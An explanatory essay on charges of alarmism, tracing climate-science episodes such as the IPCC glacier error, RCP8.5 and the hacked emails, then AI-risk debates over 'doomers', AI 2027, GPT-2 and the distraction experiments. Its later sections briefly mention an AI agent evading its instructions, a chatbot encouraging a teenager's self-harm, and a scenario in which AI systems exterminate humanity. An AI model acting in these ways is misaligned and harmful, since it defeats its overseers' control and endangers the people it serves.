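In its 2007 report on impacts, the IPCC called the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 "very high". Glaciologists knew this was impossible. One of them, Georg Kaser, said the highest glaciers would melt only if the region warmed by 18°C and stayed that warm.

MIT Technology Review's *Climate Change Authority Admits Mistake* (2010) traced the date to a *New Scientist* news report, which the IPCC had taken second-hand from another document. The geographer Graham Cogley, who found that source, also found an article estimating that the glaciers could shrink to a fifth of their area by 2350, so someone may have swapped two digits. An IPCC co-chair confirmed only the *New Scientist* source.

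The IPCC had a chance to catch the mistake. According to the report's next sentence, 100,000 square kilometres of ice would remain in 2035, the year by which the glaciers were supposed to have disappeared. A reviewer pointed out the contradiction, according to Scientific American, but the IPCC printed both sentences.

The panel then handled the error badly. When an Indian government paper disputed the danger to the glaciers in November 2009, the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, called the paper "voodoo science". In January the IPCC (2010) expressed regret that one paragraph of a 938-page volume contained "poorly substantiated estimates". Berini (2010) recounts on the website Skeptical Science that a later review by the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, found that the IPCC had taken more than a month to respond and even then had not plainly retracted the claim.

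The InterAcademy Council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) urged the IPCC to be more open about its methods and to plan for rapid responses to crises. It also noted that the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency had checked the report on impacts and concluded that errors did not affect its key findings. According to Carbon Brief's *Glaciergate a year on*, critics searched for a year and found no other substantial error. But the Dutch agency also found that the IPCC's summary concentrated on the most harmful effects without making that choice clear, which supports a mild version of the charge of alarmism.

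### A worst case labelled "business as usual"

A more widespread overstatement concerned future emissions. Nobody can predict how much coal people will burn in 2080, so climate modellers run a few fixed scenarios. The highest scenario in the set published in 2011 was RCP8.5, named for the 8.5 watts per square metre of forcing it reaches in 2100. In that scenario, coal use grows fivefold over the century.

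Researchers chose RCP8.5 from about the 90th percentile of published scenarios that assumed no climate policy, according to *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026). That ranking did not mean it had a 10 percent chance of happening, because, as *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* explains, modellers had not designed the scenarios to be equally likely. Yet many scientists called RCP8.5 "business as usual", so readers could reasonably conclude that the world was heading for nearly 5°C of warming unless governments acted.

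Hausfather, Peters and Forster blame this partly on poor communication between the energy modellers who build the scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. The scenario also looked more plausible in 2011, when global emissions had just risen by 30 percent in a decade. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) write in *Factcheck* that emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s and have since been closer to RCP4.5, one of the two middle scenarios.

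In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters wrote in *Nature* that scientists should stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one. Several colleagues objected. *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) defended the scenario because its total emissions were within 1 percent of the historical total. That was true, but most of those emissions dated from before the scenario and actual emissions diverged, so the total was slow to show the difference. Gavin Schmidt, a co-author of the study of past projections, was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual" but thought the change "just not very substantive" (Gavin (2020), in *BAU wow wow*). Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, objected on political grounds, because an earlier piece by Hausfather had already helped a *Wall Street Journal* writer dismiss the need for rapid cuts in emissions.

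Hausfather and Peters have largely won the argument, now that modellers have dropped such high emissions from their newest scenarios. Hausfather's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026) puts warming in 2100 at 3.3°C under the new top scenario, compared with 4.7°C under its predecessor. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, who designed the new scenarios, add in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (2026) that plausibility is a subjective judgment.

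Only part of the fall in projected warming is real. Today's policies point to about 2.8°C, roughly 1.7°C less than RCP8.5. But the older scenarios without climate policy averaged about 3.5°C, so Hausfather, Peters and Forster attribute about 0.7°C of the difference to cheaper clean energy and climate policy. The other 1°C was never likely to happen. Under current policies, there is still a one-in-four chance of passing 4°C by 2150.

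Opponents used the mistake, as Michael Mann had feared they would. In May 2025 a White House order on scientific standards listed RCP8.5 among its examples of misleading science and cited scientists' warnings against presenting it as likely. A year later President Trump announced that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were wrong. McSweeney and his colleagues point out that the IPCC does not design or retire scenarios. In *The Retreat Continues* (2026), Pielke, a long-standing critic of the high scenarios, presented the final numbers as a further retreat.

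Mann was right about the political damage, but keeping quiet would probably have done more. The White House order was accurate about how scientists had misused RCP8.5, and it would have been more damaging if no climate scientist had objected to that misuse first. Researchers could have avoided most of the trouble by labelling the scenario a worst case from the start.

### The hacked emails

The best-known attack on climate scientists' honesty concerned their emails, not a forecast. In November 2009, weeks before the Copenhagen summit, someone broke into a server at the University of East Anglia in England and published more than 1,000 emails from its Climatic Research Unit, which maintains one of the main records of global temperature. *In new row, UN climate body to probe Himalayan glacier forecast* (Hood, 2010) reported that sceptics took the emails as evidence of attempts to skew the case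 for global warming.

In the most quoted email, from 1999, the unit's director, Phil Jones, described using a colleague's "trick" to "hide the decline". He was drawing a graph of past temperatures estimated from tree rings. Some tree-ring records stop tracking temperature after about 1960 and appear to show cooling while thermometers show warming. Jones replaced the misleading stretch with thermometer readings and joined them to the earlier tree-ring estimates in one smooth line. Many people wrongly assumed that "the decline" meant a fall in actual temperatures. Other emails were harder to excuse. Jones had asked colleagues to delete messages about an IPCC report, and he wrote of keeping two papers out of it, though the IPCC eventually cited both.

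Several inquiries in Britain and the United States cleared the scientists of fabricating or manipulating data. The most detailed, led by the former civil servant Muir Russell, concluded in July 2010 that their "rigour and honesty as scientists are not in doubt". His team also downloaded public weather-station data, built its own temperature record in less than two days, and got similar results. But the inquiry called Jones's graph misleading, because the caption didn't explain the join, and criticised the university for resisting requests for information. Richard Muller, a physicist who had condemned the graph, rebuilt the temperature record with a new team and announced in 2011 that it agreed with the existing ones.

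The inquiries reported long after the headlines, but public trust did not collapse in the meantime. In American surveys by Anthony Leiserowitz and colleagues, the share of people who thought global warming was happening fell from 71 percent in November 2008 to 57 percent in January 2010. Trust in scientists also fell, mostly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic values, but about three-quarters of Americans still trusted scientists on global warming, more than trusted any other source. By September 2012, the share who thought warming was happening had recovered to 70 percent.

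The emails probably caused only part of the dip, since the recession and the cold weather came at the same time. News coverage of the climate had also fallen, and most respondents had not heard of the emails. A separate Stanford survey in 2010 found that about 70 percent of Americans trusted environmental scientists at least moderately, no fewer than before the affair.

So the emails and the glacier error probably did modest damage to public trust, and most of it faded within three years. The damage may have lasted longer among conservatives, but these surveys can't separate the effect of the emails from that of a partisan split that was already widening. The scientists suffered more than their field did. Jones stepped aside during the inquiries and received death threats.

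### Does advocacy cost scientists credibility?

Scientists may also invite the charge of alarmism by calling for action. John Kotcher and colleagues tested this in 2017 by showing 1,235 Americans a short biography of a fictional climate scientist and one of six Facebook posts under his name. In some he only described a finding or discussed the risks, and in others he urged action in general or backed a specific policy.

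The scientist lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power plants, not when he called for limits on carbon dioxide from coal plants. No version of the post reduced trust in climate scientists as a group. His credibility seems to have depended more on which policy he advocated than on whether he advocated one.

But one Facebook post by a stranger is a weak test of what happens over a career, or when a whole profession appears to take sides. Floyd Zhang studied a much more partisan act, the journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden in 2020. In an experiment with more than 4,000 Americans, he told some of them about the endorsement. This made Trump supporters trust *Nature* much less and made them less willing to read its articles on Covid vaccines, while Biden supporters' trust hardly changed. Together, the experiments suggest that scientists lose little trust when they call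 for action on a danger, but a lot when they back a candidate.

### Seepage and the "pause"

The charge of alarmism may also have changed how scientists talk. *Seepage*, a 2015 paper by Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues, argued that scientists had absorbed their opponents' way of describing the evidence even while arguing against them. The paper drew on psychology to suggest three reasons. Scientists who fear the label "alarmist" may soften their claims to avoid fitting the stereotype. They may hear a loud minority so often that they overestimate how many people agree with it. And because people tend to think that propaganda works only on others, scientists may not notice its effect on themselves.

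The main example was the supposed pause in global warming. A strong El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific, made 1998 exceptionally hot. In its 2013 summary, the IPCC put the warming trend from 1998 to 2012 at only 0.05°C per decade, compared with 0.12°C since 1951. But it warned that short trends depend heavily on when they begin. The apparent pause depended on starting in 1998, since the trends for 15-year periods starting in 1995, 1996 and 1997 were 0.13, 0.14 and 0.07°C per decade.

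After opponents announced that warming had stopped, scientists began writing papers about the "pause" or "hiatus". Lewandowsky and his colleagues examined more than 40 such studies, according to Inside Climate News' *Climate Denial Takes a Toll on Scientists—and Science*. They argued that by treating an ordinary fluctuation as something that needed a name and an explanation, scientists had made their opponents' claim seem more reasonable. Some climate scientists recognised the problem. In Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Voices from the climate community on "seepage"*, Stefan Rahmstorf of the Potsdam Institute called the evidence convincing, and another scientist admitted that the pressure probably led them to "water down what I say".

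Richard Betts of Britain's Met Office disagreed. He thought scientists had studied the slowdown to understand how the climate varies from decade to decade, which they had worked on long before opponents took it up. In 2016 John Fyfe and colleagues, including Mann, also argued that the slowdown was real, in the sense that the surface had warmed more slowly than before and more slowly than most models had projected. Research into it taught scientists more about how the Pacific stores heat.

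The case for seepage is convincing for scientists' vocabulary, because "pause" implies that warming stopped, and it hadn't. The case is much weaker for their research. A researcher who has absorbed a false argument and one who is curious about an odd stretch of data may write the same paper, so we can't distinguish them by counting papers. The research also didn't stop scientists from recognising that warming had continued, and 2014, 2015 and 2016 each set a new record for global temperature.

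### Twelve years to save the planet

In October 2018 the IPCC reported that keeping warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot would require cutting global carbon dioxide emissions by about 45 percent from 2010 levels by 2030. The *Guardian*'s headline was "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN". Three months later Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a new member of the US Congress, said that young people felt the world would end in 12 years if nobody addressed climate change. She later said she had not meant it literally.

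The IPCC had described what it would take to meet a target, but the headline presented this as a date for catastrophe, and many people who repeated it dropped the condition. Myles Allen, who helped write the report, asked campaigners in 2019 to stop claiming that something terrible would happen in 2030, because harm grows with each increment of warming and nothing special happens at 1.5°C. The same year, Shinichiro Asayama and colleagues warned in *Nature Climate Change* that people might stop believing climate scientists once a deadline passed and life went on.

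The 1.5°C goal did help change policy. Britain's climate advisers drew on the 2018 report when they recommended cutting net emissions to zero by 2050, and Parliament made the target law in June 2019. Many other governments adopted similar targets. A climate campaigner's essay, *Notes from the other existential risk*, credits the number with focusing attention and giving advocates a standard to hold governments to.

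But the essay also argues that 1.5°C became a "cliff edge" in people's minds, and that when 2024 became the first calendar year above it, campaigners had to explain that the fight was not lost and that every fraction of a degree matters. This is one campaigner's impression, and governments have not simply abandoned the target. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice still treated 1.5°C as the main temperature goal of the Paris Agreement. Some scientists, however, have abandoned it. When Hausfather, Peters and Forster quoted the 2020 *Nature* article this May, they changed its goal from 1.5°C to "well below 2C" and explained in a footnote that "that ship has unfortunately sailed".

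Bill Gates, who has spent billions of dollars on clean energy and global health, criticised alarmism from inside the climate movement. In an October 2025 memo, he wrote that climate change would have serious consequences but would not end civilisation, and that a "doomsday view" had led people to focus too much on near-term emissions targets. President Trump then declared victory over the climate "hoax", and Gates called this a gigantic misreading of the memo.

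Several scientists replied that Gates was attacking a claim that mainstream climate science doesn't make. They were right about the IPCC, which has never forecast the end of civilisation, but some campaigners and politicians had come close to doing so. Katharine Hayhoe objected that climate change makes problems such as poverty and disease worse, so Gates was wrong to treat them as competing priorities. Her objection doesn't contradict his complaint about doomsday language.

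### "Doomers" and false alarms

People who warn of an AI catastrophe face a similar charge, usually by being called "doomers". In climate debates, "doomism" normally means the belief that it is too late to act, but in AI debates people use "doomer" for almost anyone who takes the risk of catastrophe seriously. That includes people who want regulation because they think it can still work, so the label makes their calls for safety testing sound like despair.

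David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, has attributed the warnings to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the latest alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election. These claims are about motives, and the warnings could be accurate even if Sacks were right about who funds them. He made a more testable claim in August 2025, when he wrote that the "doomer narratives" had wrongly predicted that one AI model would improve itself and leave the others far behind, whereas the leading models were performing about equally well.

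Whether a warning was a false alarm depends on why the disaster has not happened. Sometimes the forecast was wrong. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Hospitals still needed radiologists in 2021, and Hinton later conceded he had the timing wrong.

In other cases people heeded the warning. After chemists warned in the 1970s that halocarbons would destroy the ozone layer, governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the worst of them. A NASA-led team later calculated that, without the agreement, two-thirds of the ozone would have been gone by 2065. The agreement is also one reason Hansen's 1988 scenario assumed too much halocarbon. Judged only by the outcome, both the chemists and Hansen might seem alarmist. The chemists can answer that charge well because scientists understand the reactions well enough to calculate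 what would have happened without the agreement.

Charges of alarmism sometimes come before the predicted date. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems become superhuman programmers in early 2027 and surpass people at everything within about a year. In one of its two endings, the AI systems exterminate humanity in 2030. Sacks complained more than a year before the scenario's date for self-improving AI.

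The authors have since revised their forecasts in both directions. At the end of 2025 they published a new model that put the main milestones several years later, and newspapers reported that the end of humanity had been postponed. In February 2026 they graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the measurable ones had been about two-thirds as fast as predicted. That spring they moved their dates earlier. Other forecasts have moved earlier too. When Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2022 when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task, the combined answer was 2060. A year later it was 2047.

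Revising a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, and publicly grading it is better. But *AI 2027* is harder to defend because it has a year in its title, and Kokotajlo's own median estimate was 2028 even when it was published. If 2027 passes without superhuman AI, opponents will cite the title much as they will cite the 12 years in 2030, and few will mention the uncertainty. The campaigner who described the climate movement's cliff edge suspects that arguments over when artificial general intelligence will arrive have the same weakness, because there may be no single moment when the technology turns from safe to dangerous.

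Critics' favourite example of an AI false alarm is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations, and many journalists reported that it was "too dangerous to release". OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Many researchers concluded that the warning had been overblown or a publicity stunt.

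OpenAI, though, had called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. It had not predicted a disaster. People later used more capable models for spam, fraud and propaganda, so the company was right about the kind of harm and probably too worried about this model. Unlike the chemists, it can't show that its caution prevented anything, because nobody has calculated what would have happened if it had released the full model in February. The delay left researchers without the full model for nine months and gave critics an example that they still use against later warnings.

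## Do warnings about the future crowd out present harms?

Someone can believe a warning about the future and still resent it, because acting on it takes money and attention that people in trouble today also need. Climate researchers have argued for decades about how much to spend now on damage a century away, whether to prepare for a warmer world while trying to prevent it, and whether the public ignores dangers that seem remote. Critics of AI warnings object more bluntly that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does.

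### A trillion dollars of damage in a hundred years

Suppose climate change will cause $1 trillion of damage in 100 years, and a government could prevent it by spending money now. Economists work out how much is worth spending by discounting, which reduces the value of a future sum by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. Preventing the damage is worth about $249 billion today at a discount rate of 1.4 percent a year, but about $15 billion at 4.3 percent.

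CORE Econ's textbook unit *Unit 9 Lenders and borrowers and differences in wealth* attributes these rates to two economists who disagreed about how quickly to cut emissions. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the UK government used the lower rate and called for deep, immediate cuts. William Nordhaus, who later disputed Weitzman's dismal theorem, used the higher rate and recommended a slower start. Stern wanted a carbon price of $360 a ton by 2015, compared with Nordhaus's $35.

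Economists usually build the rate from a simple formula:

discount rate = pure time preference + (aversion to inequality × growth rate)

Aversion to inequality measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Stern set it at 1, so a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. He expected incomes to grow by 1.3 percent a year, which would make people about 3.6 times richer after a century, so the $1 trillion would count as $275 billion. Pure time preference discounts a benefit only because it comes later. Stern set it at 0.1 percent a year, to allow for the chance that humanity dies out before then. That takes off another tenth and leaves $249 billion.

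In CORE Econ's account, Nordhaus agreed about growth but added 3 percent a year for impatience, which he inferred from market interest rates. This divides the value of a benefit a century away by about 19. Almost the whole gap therefore comes from one ethical choice about whether to count a person's welfare for less because she will be born later. Critics replied that people may be impatient about their own pleasures but have no right to discount somebody else's needs on that basis.

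Nordhaus also had an economic argument. If investments earn 4.3 percent a year, $15 billion invested today will grow to $1 trillion in a century. A government that instead spends $249 billion now to prevent $1 trillion of damage in a century makes a poor bargain, even for the people it wants to help. *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (Nordhaus, 2006) recommended a "climate-policy ramp", in which societies first invest in machinery, education and low-carbon research and tighten their limits on emissions as they grow richer. This is a good argument if somebody makes the investment and leaves it for future generations, and if money can make up for what they lose, but neither condition is certain to hold.

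Nordhaus also tried to show that Stern's near-zero time preference led to absurd results. Suppose scientists found a wrinkle in the climate system that would cost 0.01 percent of the world's output every year, starting in 2200. He calculated that Stern's method would justify paying 15 percent of a year's world consumption, about $7 trillion, to remove it. The sum is so large because the small annual loss continues forever and the method barely discounts it.

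The Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta raised a similar problem, and the Cato Institute (2006), a libertarian think tank, quoted him with approval. If investments earn 4 percent a year and time preference is 0.1 percent, Stern's assumptions imply that people should save 97.5 percent of their income for their descendants. They should save enough for consumption to grow by 3.9 percent a year, which means reinvesting 3.9 of every 4 dollars they earn.

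Stern could have avoided much of this without favouring his own generation. If he had set aversion to inequality at 2, the optimal saving rate in the same model would be about 49 percent. That is still far too high, but his discount rate would have risen to 2.7 percent, and the $1 trillion would be worth about $70 billion today. People who care equally about future generations can therefore reach very different answers, because those generations will probably be richer than ours.

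The Stern Review also made distant losses sound immediate. Its summary put the cost of inaction at 5 percent or more of global GDP each year, "now and forever". Nordhaus pointed out that this figure was a kind of long-run average. In one of the review's more severe scenarios, losses were below 1 percent of output in 2050, 2.9 percent in 2100 and 13.8 percent in 2200, and the loss today appeared to be zero. Few newspaper readers could have guessed that the losses came so late. Still, Nordhaus called the review's results correct "in sign if not in size" and praised its call for a price on carbon.

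Since then, the US government's estimate of the damage from each extra ton of carbon dioxide has gone from $42 under Barack Obama to $7 or less in Donald Trump's first term and then to $190 under Joe Biden (Kemp and Van Doren, 2025). Writing in a Cato Institute magazine, Kemp and Van Doren attribute much of the change to discount rates, although Trump's officials also counted only damage inside the United States. Someone who heard only the three figures might think that scientists kept changing their minds about the climate.

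Discounting matters much less for nearer dangers. If the $1 trillion of damage were 20 years away, preventing it would be worth $757 billion at Stern's rate and $431 billion at Nordhaus's. Many people who fear an AI catastrophe think it could happen within a few decades, so they can justify acting now without Stern's ethics. They mainly have to persuade people that the catastrophe is likely enough to deserve attention.

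### Why advocates avoided talking about adaptation

Climate specialists distinguish mitigation (cutting emissions) from adaptation (coping with the warming that happens anyway, for example by building sea walls or planting drought-resistant crops). Policymakers considered adaptation an important option in the 1980s, but for much of the next two decades, many advocates of emissions cuts would hardly discuss it. Al Gore called it a "kind of laziness" in 1992. "People thought that adaptation meant giving up on mitigation efforts," Richard Klein of the Stockholm Environment Institute recalled in Pacific Standard's *Pushing Past the Taboo of Climate Adaptation*.

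Their fear was reasonable, because a government that has just built a sea wall might feel less urgency about closing coal plants, much as insured people tend to take more risks, which economists call moral hazard. The wall would also protect only the people behind it, whereas emissions cuts help everyone.

Roger Pielke Jr. and three other policy scholars attacked this attitude in *Nature*. *Lifting the taboo on adaptation* (Pielke, Prins and colleagues, 2007) argued that emissions cuts would take decades to have a noticeable effect on the climate, and that people were becoming more vulnerable for reasons unrelated to greenhouse gases. In the Philippines, officials had begun to plan for seas rising by 1 to 3 millimetres a year, while people were pumping out so much groundwater that the land was sinking by several centimetres a year, and in places by more than ten. The paper also cited an estimate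 that the number of people at risk from malaria would double by 2080 without any climate change, and that climate change would add at most 7 percent.

They objected to the UN climate treaty for the same reason. The treaty treated adaptation as a response to man-made warming alone, so its funds were meant to cover only the extra harm from greenhouse gases. A poor country could get help with the extra flooding that warming caused but not with the much larger floods it already had. Developing countries asked for more attention to adaptation in 2002, and these critics thought that campaigners who resisted this were leaving millions of poor people exposed.

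Pielke and his colleagues were right about the decades immediately ahead. Their examples are less persuasive over longer periods, because today's emissions will affect sea level long after 2080 and some places will become too expensive to defend. But this is a reason to both cut emissions and adapt, and it doesn't justify keeping quiet about either.

Experiments have found little sign that talking about adaptation weakens support for emissions cuts. *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?* (Carrico, Truelove and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which people read about an irrigation technology, presented as a way to either save water, cut emissions or cope with drought. Political moderates who read the drought version gave climate change a higher priority than those who read the others. A second experiment did not repeat that result, but neither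 found that adaptation reduced support for emissions cuts. When 800 people in Britain read about either adaptation or emissions cuts in 2014, it made no overall difference to their support for cutting emissions, though those who had cared least about climate change were somewhat more supportive after reading about adaptation.

Advocates have had the same worry about geoengineering, such as reflecting sunlight away from the earth or removing carbon dioxide from the air. *Presenting Balanced Geoengineering Information Has Little Effect on Mitigation Engagement* (2022) tested this worry on about 340,000 Facebook users by measuring whether they then supported a large environmental charity. Mentioning geoengineering mostly made no difference, except when the messenger or wording was extreme. This test is better evidence than a questionnaire because it recorded what people did.

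None of these experiments tested how governments divide a budget between adaptation, such as sea walls, and mitigation, such as wind farms. Governments may trade one off against the other even if voters do not. But the advocates' fear was largely about public support, and the evidence is against them on that point. Gore eventually changed his mind. Pielke's *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation* quotes him telling *The Economist*, "Poor countries are vulnerable and need our help."

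### Does a danger have to feel close?

Many communicators thought people ignored climate change because they pictured it happening to polar bears, or to strangers in 2100. Psychologists call this sense of remoteness psychological distance. The usual advice was to reduce it by talking about local floods and this summer's heat.

Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023), in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, reviewed the research and found little support for the advice to make climate change feel closer. In opinion polls, most people already said that it was happening now and nearby. People who saw it as distant were not necessarily less willing to act, and messages that made it feel closer did not reliably lead to more action. Van Valkengoed told Grist that the mistaken belief that most people see climate change as distant could help explain why people underestimate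 how much others care, which may discourage them from organising and politicians from passing laws.

The older advice may have been more accurate when communicators first gave it, since fewer people had seen any damage. But *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) summarises studies which found that even people who live through floods or heatwaves tend to take climate change only a little more seriously, on average. Reading a leaflet about a flood will probably have less effect than living through one.

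### Do people run out of worry?

The psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so worrying more about one danger makes them worry less about others. Climate concern fell during the recession of the late 2000s, which seemed to confirm her idea, though the recession was only one possible cause of the drop.

The COVID-19 pandemic was a much harsher test, because a deadly new danger reached almost everyone within weeks. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19*, surveyed 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during a strict lockdown. On three of four questions about how serious climate change was, answers hardly changed. On the fourth, about the danger to respondents and their families, the average fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. Respondents were almost evenly split over whether COVID-19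 or climate change was the bigger future threat to Britain. For the world, 55 percent thought climate change was the bigger threat, and 33 percent chose COVID-19.

But people talked about climate change much less. The same researchers examined about 124 million British tweets and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145 to 0.064 percent. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) found that people in the United States shared 80 percent less climate content on Facebook as the virus spread in spring 2020. Sharing picked up briefly that autumn, during record wildfires, and then dropped again.

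Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, also found that as attention to COVID-19 rose in the United States, Italy and China, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. They concluded that people may have a finite pool of attention, but that there was only limited evidence for a finite pool of worry. Weber, who proposed the original idea, was a co-author.

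Other results are mixed. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite a small drop in climate concern in Norway during the pandemic, and an experiment in which reminding Europeans of COVID-19 or Russian aggression reduced their support for climate policies. In their own survey of 2,014 Ukrainians in autumn 2023, more than half said the war had completely changed their lives, yet 49 percent were worried about suffering climate-related weather within three years. Without a prewar survey, we can't tell how many would have worried in peacetime.

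Still, worry and attention do seem to differ, and the difference matters for policy. Someone can worry about a danger for years without mentioning it to her representative. Legislators respond to what people raise with them, and people can raise only a few issues at once.

### The case against "doomsday" talk

In June 2023, weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction, *Nature* published the editorial that Huw Price answered, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It argued that stories about an all-powerful machine encourage countries to race for it, which helps technology companies attract investment and resist regulation. It also argued that these stories let a narrow group of executives and engineers dominate the debate, while people already harmed by AI are left out.

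Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, prominent critics of the industry, made a similar case in *Scientific American* that year. They wanted people to focus on wrongful arrests, surveillance and faked pornography, and they thought that talk of human extinction suited the companies. A company loses little by agreeing to rules for machines that do not exist yet. But several AI companies opposed a 2024 California bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm, which suggests that such talk does not always suit them.

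The critics' strongest argument is that governments have limited capacity. A legislature passes few laws on any one technology, and a regulator with ten AI specialists cannot have all of them study both hiring software and biological weapons. The evidence from the pandemic partly supports the critics, since it shows that a dramatic new danger can drive other subjects out of public conversation.

People who want to treat present and future risks together reply that the two often have the same cause. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to harm himself and an AI agent that evades its instructions are both systems whose developers failed to control them. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has also argued that an existential catastrophe could happen gradually, as smaller harms such as manipulation and the erosion of trust accumulate until a society can no longer recover from a shock. If she is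 right, someone who works on present harms is also working on existential risk.

### Do headlines about extinction distract people?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the distraction claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

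Participants in three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, about either AI as a threat to humanity's survival, its present harms, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study they judged how capable AI was of causing each one. The researchers realised that this question might mix up two things, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The third study used all three questions.

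The extinction headlines did affect people's views of extinction. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the increase was 0.31, but this result was weak once the researchers adjusted for the number of tests. They had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many, a few will look significant by chance.

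The distraction claim depends on how the same headlines changed views of immediate harms:

| Question about immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Significant after adjustment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
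| Size of their impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| Size of their impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |

Six of the seven changes in the table are positive, whereas most should be negative if extinction headlines distracted people. The exception, a 0.42-point fall in perceived impact, is the largest change. It just missed the usual threshold for significance, and the third study, which had more participants, found a small change in the other direction. In every group of that study, participants rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

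The title of the paper is a little too confident. The results rule out a large and consistent distraction effect, but a small one on perceived impact remains possible. The experiment was also a weak test of distraction, because participants read five short items once, answered straight away, and could rate extinction higher without rating bias lower. Years of news coverage might have a different effect.

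A survey of the public also can't show whether extinction warnings displace other work in institutions, which is what *Nature* and its allies were mostly worried about. A senator who spends the year on a bill about rogue AI may have no time for one about hiring software, even if her voters are concerned about both. A foundation can't give the same money to two groups, and an editor has limited space on the front page. To find out whether this displacement happens, researchers would have to count hearings, grants and articles before and after the warnings became prominent. Hoes and Gilardi have shown that the public can hold both concerns at once, which makes it harder to blame voters if institutions neglect one of them.

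### Talking about jobs and children

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe have concluded that they should campaign mainly about everyday harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced a lasting public movement and that messages about everyday harms could. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the campaign agency Blue State. They say openly that they want to mobilise the public, and that they hope the resulting pressure will lead to rules that also reduce catastrophic risk.

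In a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. When asked about particular effects of AI, 57 percent were concerned about jobs and 60 percent about human relationships. Among parents, 69 percent worried that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI. AI has been in the news often since then, so its low ranking may be out of date.

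In October 2025 the team tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Messages about inequality and mental health did poorly, and those about existential risk came last.

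This method is good at ranking messages, but it can't show how well any of them works. The extinction messages could have come last and still persuaded many people. The researchers also didn't check whether anyone signed a petition or called a politician. With only three messages per theme, one weak message could lower a whole theme's average, as a message about an AI therapist did for mental health.

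The authors suggest that extinction messages are weak partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth, but they admit they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms operate in the case of AI. Their advice also resembles earlier advice to climate communicators about reducing psychological distance, and making climate change feel closer did not reliably make people act. Jobs, the winning theme, had a similar problem. People in focus groups cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

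Their best evidence that concrete harms draw public attention comes from Google searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero through the extinction statement and the first international AI safety summit. Searches rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, were suing OpenAI. Search data are volatile, as they acknowledge, but one family's story apparently raised interest in regulation more than a warning from the heads of three AI companies did.

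### Can rules against present harms prevent a catastrophe?

Environmental law suggests that a rule against a present harm can also reduce a future one, depending on how the rule works. If a limit on soot leads a company to close a coal plant, carbon dioxide emissions fall as well. But many American power stations met the acid rain limits of the 1990s by removing sulphur from their smoke or burning coal with less of it, which made the air cleaner but left their carbon dioxide emissions much as before.

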